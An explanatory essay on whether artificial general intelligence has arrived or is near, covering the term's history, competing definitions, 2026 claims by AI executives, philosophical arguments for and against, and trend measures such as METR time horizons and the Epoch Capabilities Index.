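# Has AGI Been Reached, and Is It Near? How to Judge the Claims and the Pace of AI Progress

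## What AGI means and why the question is now disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though the exact threshold is disputed. A chess engine or route planner is narrow AI because it does only one kind of task, often far better than any person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

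For most of the term's history, AGI was something researchers hoped for or feared. Then in September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Many researchers disagree. The dispute is partly about what the machines can do, but a good part of it is about what "AGI" means. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), much of the confusion over whether AGI exists, is near or is even possible comes from people using different definitions without saying so.

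### Where the term came from

The first person known to have used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper considers how arms races would change once factories and armies could run without people. It defines AGI as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in nearly any part of industrial or military work that requires intelligence. The jobs it gives as examples are running a mine, piloting an airplane, and planning a battle. The definition does not require the machine to be conscious or to work like a brain.

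The phrase caught on only after other people invented it again. In the early 2000s the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy other researchers by implying that their AI was not real. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he emailed friends for alternatives and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to around 2002, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001.

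In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel said the name "lacked a certain pizazz", but he thought the alternatives were worse. "Strong AI" implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed wrong for a chess champion like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used the term for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Even "general" bothered Goertzel a little, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

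The book's definition required a system to have some self-understanding and self-control, to solve varied and complex problems, and to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Gubrud's systems also had to acquire knowledge, but they needed only the competence for the job, not self-understanding. So the term had two somewhat different meanings almost from the start.

The people who took up the term AGI in the 2000s were outsiders. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes their community as having come through the lean years of the 1990s, when, Goertzel recalls, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". They expected machines to surpass the human level eventually, but they distinguished how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first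 large language models, the type of text-producing program behind today's chatbots, were general because they could attempt many kinds of task, though they weren't very good at most of them.

That distinction faded once companies took up the term. OpenAI's 2018 Charter described AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which already requires more than matching humans. The company's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", with superintelligence as the next stage. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), kept AGI in the sentence that states OpenAI's mission, but wrote of superintelligence when discussing who might hold power in the future. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine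 is conscious.

Money played a part in this. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed that OpenAI could not declare AGI before reaching a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that such a clause can reward a company for delaying the declaration or keeping its terms vague. Brockman said in September that the word no longer triggers anything in a contract. But business was not the only cause. Gubrud argued in 1997 that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability at once, because it would not tire, could draw directly on databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. If he is right, machines were never likely to stop at the human level.

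### Three families of definition

More evidence about what AI systems can do will not settle what "AGI" means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) illustrates this with an episode from 2023, when a research team claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). Supporters and critics largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

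Dozens of definitions are in circulation, and most of the ones that matter belong to three families.

One family of definitions is based on the breadth of cognitive ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They draw on human intelligence testing to divide cognitive ability into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision. Burnell and colleagues use a different list of ten and compare the AI with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

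Another family of definitions is based on economic substitution, meaning whether AI could do the work people are paid to do. It includes the definition in OpenAI's Charter and one common in surveys of experts, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives as systems able to carry out most professions "at least as well as a typical human".

The remaining family is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that skill "is merely the output of the process of intelligence". Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. Other things being equal, Chollet would call the first player more intelligent.

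Any definition that compares AI with humans, whichever family it belongs to, must also specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan note that the companies' definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, an average person, or humanity as a whole. These standards differ greatly. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, requires expert performance across the vast majority of non-physical work, including complex projects that last for months. A typical member of most professions would not meet that standard outside their own field, and neither would the well-educated adult.

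### Models, agents and tests

Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, and then train it further to follow instructions. The resulting program takes in text, and now also images and sound, and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run another program or recall last week's conversation. It needs a harness to do these things, which is software that gives the model memory, tools and repeated attempts.

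Suppose someone asks for a software bug to be fixed. The harness passes the request to the model with a list of commands the model may use. The model answers with a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command and sends the file's contents back to the model as new text. The model proposes a change, the harness makes it and runs the software's tests, and any error messages go back to the model for another try. This continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Many harnesses also keep notes between sessions or hand parts of the job to other copies of the model.

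A model in this kind of harness is usually called an agent, though people use that word almost as loosely as AGI. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that people apply it to systems that merely call a tool, systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, and systems that change their behaviour over time. Below, "agent" has the second meaning.

To judge an AI's intelligence, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, since companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and people will use the whole system anyway. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model will look more intelligent in a better harness. This is a little like concluding that a person has become cleverer because they were given a calculator.

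Most of the evidence about what these systems can do comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It might be five hundred mathematics problems, each with one correct answer. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. A benchmark can also mislead from the start if developers trained the model on text that contained the questions, which is why Burnell and colleagues want test questions to stay private.

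Benchmark percentages are hard to relate to ordinary life, so researchers also measure an AI's time horizon. They collect tasks of many lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs for each, and find the length at which the AI succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the AI itself may need ten minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, often much shorter, because reliability tends to fall as tasks get longer.

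Any single number of this kind can hide a jagged profile, in which some abilities are superhuman and others are below those of an ordinary adult. People's abilities are uneven too, but someone who can do advanced physics can nearly always remember what happened yesterday, and it isn't safe to assume the same of an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% on their own scale while being unable to store long-term memories, and would then have "a form of 'amnesia'" that the total does not reveal. Much of the argument about AGI is over whether great strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, or whether a system's weakest ability should determine if it counts as AGI.

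By December 2026 the leading publicly available models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, had very great strengths. Working as agents, such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Famous open problems have also been solved with AI. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October with a computer-checked proof. A good deal of computer science had rested on this conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics, followed in November, also with AI. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

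### Here, near, and world-changing

Public arguments about AGI tend to conflate three questions: whether it is here, whether it is near, and whether it has changed the world. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others. For example, they take an AI proof of a great theorem as a reason to expect mass unemployment, or little change in the labour market as a reason to think the theorem can't have been so hard.

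Bookkeeping shows why whether AGI has been reached, whether it is near, and whether AI is replacing workers are separate questions. Suppose a laboratory built a system that could do every mental task a well-educated adult can, including bookkeeping, but that cost ten thousand dollars an hour to run. AGI would be here by a breadth definition, but no bookkeeper would have lost a job. If instead the best AI in the world could only keep books, but did so for pennies, and research on anything broader had stalled, AGI would be neither here nor near, yet a whole occupation would be disappearing. If that research resumed, AGI might be near, but this would not yet change how anyone's books were kept. And if the bookkeeping program were expensive, the occupation would survive whether or not the research was going well.

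People who think AGI is already here still ask whether AI will soon meet a stricter definition or reach superintelligence. They can agree that AI has passed a modest threshold and disagree by decades about when it will pass the next one.

The three questions also need different evidence. Whether AGI is here depends on how it is defined and what present systems can do. Whether it is near depends on how fast systems are improving, and whether the abilities they lack are improving along with the rest. Whether it has changed the world depends on employment, output and daily use, and therefore on diffusion, the spread of a technology from when it first becomes available to ordinary use across the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their test of AGI does not directly predict diffusion. They add that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can be worth billions without being generally intelligent.

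## The case that AGI has already been reached

The best-known claims that AGI is here come from executives at AI companies, mostly in interviews and press briefings. But most of the arguments that it is here come from a magazine essay, a comment in *Nature*, and a post on a web forum.

### What the executives said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has twice said that AGI had been reached. In September 2023 he announced, perhaps in jest, that "AGI has been achieved internally", but he withdrew the remark within hours, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He made the claim again in late 2025 on the Big Technology Podcast, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He complained that nobody had defined the term and proposed that everyone agree that "AGI kinda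 went whooshing by". It hadn't changed the world much yet, he said, "but okay, fine, we built AGIs". He wanted to move on to superintelligence, which he suggested might mean a system that could outperform any person, even one using AI, as US president or head of a major company.

In August 2026, OpenAI's leaders apparently still thought AGI was yet to come. On 26 August, TIME published Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), based on long interviews with them. In an interview released the same day, Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, from another Chinese outlet, 钛媒体, reported that OpenAI executives thought they were 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an AGI system inside the company by the end of the year. This conflicts with the claim that AGI had already "whooshed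 by" the year before, unless the term's meaning changed in between. A few days later, Altman told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes's blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026).

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Washington Post for his remark "I think we're there". But he also said he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves". He expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". When a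 reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the report that Siegler quotes.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia followed on 6 September with a post on X, which Revell reported as declaring that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* that this was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had pointed to the success of an AI agent called OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call on 26 August he dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone and said that it had already arrived for certain tasks. That last claim conflicts with the usual terminology, in which an AI that can do only certain tasks is narrow, not general.

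Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has also suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. According to Fletcher and Khan, her evidence is that the company's model Claude can write code about as well as Anthropic's top software engineers. Matching those engineers is a high standard, but it covers only one occupation.

### What the announcements are worth

None of these statements came with a test that Astra, or any other model, had passed. OpenAI published benchmark results with Astra, including new records in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, but it had not said beforehand that any particular score would amount to AGI. Reporters had to supply their own definitions, which differed. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, measured the announcement against OpenAI's Charter, which calls for "highly autonomous systems". Constantin used the company's later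 definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system that gave brilliant advice but needed a person to carry out every step might meet the later definition, yet it would fail the Charter's.

Brockman's claim is a prediction about how people will one day date an era, rather than a measurement. It might turn out to be true, but doubters have no way to check it in the meantime. Brockman could fairly reply that people rarely recognise historical turning points by running a test. Nobody certified the start of the Industrial Revolution, and he did admit that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". Still, "I think we're there" is only his opinion, and readers need reasons if they are to decide for themselves.

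Those who say AGI has been reached may also stand to gain from the claim. Huang's post highlighted the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra and the 400,000 more that were about to come online. TechSpot's reporter thought he sounded as if he were trying to sell chips. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and 新智元 argues that Altman needs to have delivered AGI before then because a profitable rival worth twice as much will have listed first. Fletcher and Khan worry that many definitions of AGI come from the companies themselves, and that a company's definition tends to reflect the strengths of its latest model.

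Commercial incentives to say AGI has arrived don't make the claim false, and companies' incentives have not always favored saying so. OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft, for example, gave at least one of the parties a reason to delay declaring AGI. The objection also doesn't apply to everyone who thinks AGI is here, since some of them are philosophy professors with no AI products to sell.

The speakers' interests matter a great deal when all they offer is an opinion, because listeners then have to rely on their judgement and candour, but much less when they offer an argument that anyone can examine. The announcements of August and September 2026 therefore add very little to the case, beyond showing that people with early access to the best models were impressed by them. The case has to rest on arguments, and three are worth taking seriously.

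### Language as a general skill

In 2023, when the best models were far weaker than they are now, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the most important parts of AGI already existed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, conceded that the models had many flaws, but predicted that people would come to see them as the first true examples of AGI. The core of their case is that language is not like other tasks, because whoever masters it can go on to an unlimited range of others. The argument can be set out as follows:

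The first premise is that an AI is general if it can take on an open-ended range of cognitive tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained it to do.

Premise 2: People can put nearly any cognitive task into words, and can usually put the solution into words too.

Premise 3: A system that has mastered language can therefore take on an open-ended range of cognitive tasks.

Premise 4: Large language models have mastered language.

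Conclusion: Large language models are general, and so AGI is already here.

A chess engine, however well it plays, cannot draft a lease, because it has no way to take in the request or produce the text. A language model can at least try, and it can then try to explain the lease to a tenant or translate it into Portuguese. People who argue that AGI has been reached are right that this is a difference in kind.

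The problem is the phrase "take on", because anyone can take on an unlimited range of topics without being good at them. Most people who use the term AGI have also wanted the system to be good at the tasks. *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, accordingly describes AGI as an AI "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". If willingness to attempt anything were enough, the first chatbot that could answer every question confidently but wrongly would have been AGI, and few people would have cared.

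Norvig replies that the first example of a thing is usually a poor one. "AGI is not solved, but it has arrived," he wrote, in a post that appears in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*. He compared it to ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945, and to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903, neither of which solved computing or aviation. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because people disagree about the minimum performance that counts as AGI. The Wrights' aeroplane was a bad one, but it left the ground under its own power with a pilot in control, and people broadly agreed that this was flying.

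The argument has nevertheless grown stronger since 2023. Back then, a critic could say that language models attempted everything and did little of it well. That no longer fairly describes systems that often finish a day's worth of skilled programming on their own. A critic now has to say which tasks the models still do badly and why those tasks should decide whether the models count as AGI.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that AI will probably continue to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others. Even within one subject, it may mix remarkable insight with mistakes that few people would make. The paper defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and holds that any attempt to reduce it to one number is arbitrary. If that is right, it is as much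 a problem for people who are sure that AI hasn't reached the human level as for those who announce that it has.

### Old goalposts

Agüera y Arcas has also suggested, in an essay with James Manyika, that AGI may already be here and "we just keep shifting the goalposts" (Noema's *AI Is Evolving*). If so, we should be able to find earlier criteria for AGI and check whether current systems meet them.

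*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AGI has arrived. Its author asked himself what he would have expected of AGI in 2018, before the early language model GPT-2 came out. He listed four abilities: to think and reason in novel ways, to plan, to achieve goals (including ones the system sets for itself along the way), and to be "flexible enough to meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He thought it hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both then about two weeks old, had the first three. He considered only the fourth open to serious debate, because neither model could make a peanut butter sandwich, which he blamed on the software around the models and the state of robotics. He granted that this was not the AGI people had pictured, which would keep learning as it worked and have a robot body, and called it "minimum viable AGI".

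In the comments, one reader thought the author had an inflated view of the models because he used them mainly for programming, where they are strongest. Another argued that AGI only means something in contrast to narrow AI, which can match humans at some things but not others, so an AGI with exceptions is a contradiction. A more sympathetic reader borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's analogy of hikers who climb into a cloud. They can't say at which step they entered it, but at some point they had better rope themselves together. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact threshold, but it will not persuade someone who sees no sign that AGI has arrived.

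A bigger problem is that the author gives the definition he thinks he would have given in 2018, but he is recalling it eight years later, after seeing the new models. Definitions that people wrote down at the time tend to be stricter. OpenAI's 2018 Charter and Gubrud's 1997 paper both require an AI that can do people's work, not just make a meaningful attempt at it.

Some critics reply that those who say AGI has arrived are the ones who moved the goalposts. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, hold that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say others have weakened the term in recent years, as the commercial stakes have grown, until it means little more than high benchmark scores. The history doesn't fully support either side, because the early definitions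 already differed and there was never a single original standard for today's systems to meet or miss. The argument from older definitions can establish only that current systems meet some of the looser ones.

The critics' evidence has also quickly become outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open due to their obscurity. But in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow has described, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which nobody could call obscure.

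### No human would pass

The most careful version of the case is a comment in *Nature* by four academics at the University of California San Diego, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, complain that people hold machines to standards that no person could meet. In outline:

Premise 1: Individual humans have general intelligence.

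Premise 2: No individual human is free of error, expert in every field, or able to do every cognitive task.

Premise 3: General intelligence therefore requires none of these things.

Premise 4: By the standards that individual humans do meet, current models do as well as they do.

Conclusion: Current models have general intelligence.

The comment assumes the first premise. It mentions the view that not even humans are generally intelligent, but sets it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI, which seems reasonable. The second premise is obviously true, and the third follows from it. Together they answer many lazy objections, such as that a model can't be intelligent because it sometimes makes things up, when people also have false memories and state them with confidence.

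They also seem to rule out some serious definitions of AGI, such as METR's, which requires expertise in nearly every kind of non-physical work, because no living person has that. But someone who prefers METR's standard can easily answer this objection. They may want to know when AI could do the work of a whole economy, which has experts in nearly everything, rather than whether an AI is as intelligent as one person.

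The main disagreement is over the fourth premise. The authors support it with three levels of evidence, which Johnson describes in an account published by their university. At the lowest level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university ran a Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and guesses who is human. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the real humans. At the next level, a system wins gold medals in academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The authors think current models meet the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because hardly any people meet it. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," says Eddy Keming Chen,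 the lead author.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that people find difficult. The obvious objection is that models may be unable to do some of the many things that people find easy. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in which philosophers discuss the *Nature* comment, contains several such objections. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence might require a system to form new goals when its situation changes. The *Nature* comment agrees that current models don't form independent goals, but denies that intelligence requires such goals. It points out that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent.

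Perhaps it could, but the comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and noticing what needs doing is one of those tasks. A baker notices that the flour is low without being asked. Daniel Story found the same problem in the comment's treatment of bodies. The comment argues that people would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent, and Story agrees that it might be. But the alien would still fail the comment's own definition if controlling a body is among the things humans do with their minds. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, makes a related objection, that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. The argument supports the claim that language models are intelligent much better than it supports the claim that they are AGI.

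Tim Maudlin, another philosopher in the discussion, objected to judging by behaviour at all. He argued that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could in principle handle any task that involves typing, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He may well be right about the meaning of "intelligent", but this matters less for AGI on most definitions. A look-up table that could do all of a bookkeeper's work would put the bookkeeper out of a job, whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

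Maudlin's further point is harder to dismiss. We infer a great deal from a person's performance because we know how people work. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation, learn a hospital's routines and admit to being out of their depth. The same score from a machine doesn't support the same inferences, because the machine may have reached it by a different route. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident answer anyway. The study is from 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, it shows why the *Nature* article can't simply say that it treats machines as we treat each other.

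Learning is the biggest problem for the fourth premise. A child learns a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of text. The authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, because both players have finished learning and the game won't change, but it is less convincing for a system that is supposed to be general. No human can do every job, but a bookkeeper who has never kept bees can usually learn to in a season or two, from a book, a neighbour and practice. For models to be on a par with humans, they would have to be able to learn an unfamiliar job in a similar way and still know it the following year.

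## The case that AGI is near: how fast AI is improving

Someone can accept every objection to the claim that AGI is here and still think it is only a year or two away. A model that can't learn beekeeping today may have a successor that can, and the leading companies now release new models every few months. On this view, the systems' current ability matters less than how fast they are improving.

The argument has four steps:

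1. The capability of AI systems is rising on a trend that researchers can measure.
2. The inputs behind the trend, mainly computing power and the money to buy it, can keep growing for some years.
3. AI has begun to speed up AI research, so the trend is more likely to steepen than to flatten.
4. Abilities that look distant at the old pace may therefore arrive soon.

Even if all of this is right, progress will lead to AGI only if the abilities that models lack are improving too. But most of the measurements come from tasks that a computer can grade, such as code that passes or fails its tests.

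### How a time horizon works

The best-known trend is in the time horizon, a measure METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Each model attempted each of METR's software and research tasks about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the results.

METR describes the drop in success on longer tasks with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 1 towards 0 as the logarithm of task length grows:

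p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and b is how sharply success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. For p to reach 80%, b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/b doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

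METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks both. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.41. On the same curve, the model would complete about a third of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. The 20-second figure isn't reliable, because it assumes that the curve holds far from the tasks used to fit it. But it does show why a long 50% horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand over the work. As Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* points out, a business that turned its operations over to an AI that succeeded half the time wouldn't last long.

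### Extending the line

METR's 2025 paper put the 50% horizon of o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, at around 110 minutes. It also found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so it slightly more than tripled each year.

The pace has since picked up. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, mostly getting results within the old margins of error. A LessWrong post on that revision, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with tasks that take people much longer than the original ones. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human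 Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

If the trend continues, the time needed to reach a target length is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the present one. An increase from a working day of 8 hours to a working month of 167 hours is about 21-fold, or 4.4 doublings. That would take 31 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 18 months if it doubles every four.

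| From | To | Doublings | Months at a 7-month doubling time | Months at 4 | Months at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | Working month (167 hours) | 4.4 | 31 | 18 | 16 |
| Working week (40 hours) | Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| Working week (40 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 40 | 23 | 20 |

If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was a week in September 2026 and the recent pace holds, some model should reach a month in about April 2027 and a year in the first half of 2028. If the 80% horizon stays a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, it will reach the same lengths about a year (3.4 doublings) later.

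Many people take a short timeline seriously because of these dates. METR's own standard for AGI includes complex projects that last for months, and if this trend continues, AI would complete half of such projects, at least in software, within about two years. Almost all of the uncertainty in this projection comes from its inputs rather than the arithmetic.

One limit of this evidence is the kind of task it covers. METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all its original tasks came from software engineering or research, while AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. It looked for similar trends elsewhere, including in self-driving and in using a computer's ordinary interface, but much of the data there was less reliable. Naam (2026) also points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons OpenAI and Google have measured on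 their own staff's work are far shorter than the ones people extrapolate from METR's chart.

The horizons are also hard to measure, and they get harder to measure as they get longer. When METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, the range of plausible values was extremely wide. "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there," Joel Becker of METR said in the Coast FM report. METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on a task to find out how long it takes, and sometimes none of them finishes it.

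ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR had treated each task's human time as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times showed that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time is less sensitive because if every human time is too long by the same proportion, the whole line moves up without getting steeper. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would shift the dates above by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to better people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are.

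A more basic worry is that multiplying a task's length by a given factor may not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Between about two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through much of this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so part of the acceleration that METR noticed at the time may have come from the way the horizon is measured. But outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, and the horizon has kept doubling quickly well past half an hour, so the objection is weaker today than it was a couple of years ago.

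### Other measures of progress

Time horizons depend on one organisation's choice of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, instead combines many benchmarks into one scale. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because newer models score near the maximum on old benchmarks and early models score close to zero on new ones. But if enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, statisticians can jointly estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. Chess ratings similarly use shared opponents to compare players who have never met.

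Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 169. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That gain of five points in about two months is roughly twice what the trend would predict, but it comes from only one model, and progress looks uneven when companies release many improvements at once. No one knows whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point near the bottom, because the statistical method determines the size of a point.

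Epoch AI also checked whether capabilities improved faster after the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Three of its four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, accelerated at about that time. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, rose at a constant rate. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, models have improved fastest where developers focused their training, and the faster gains on the other three measures do not represent the pace of AI progress in general.

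This training is reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt problems and reward it when its answers pass a check. It comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the trend will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of a company's computing power. A company can multiply a tiny share by ten without using much more of its total computing power, but a share that is already half of the total can at most double.

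Pretraining has its own measure, called loss. To calculate it, researchers take text the model has not seen, find the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A related number, perplexity, is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

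In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% a year to about 14%. One would ordinarily expect progress to slow, because each further reduction in loss tends to need a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

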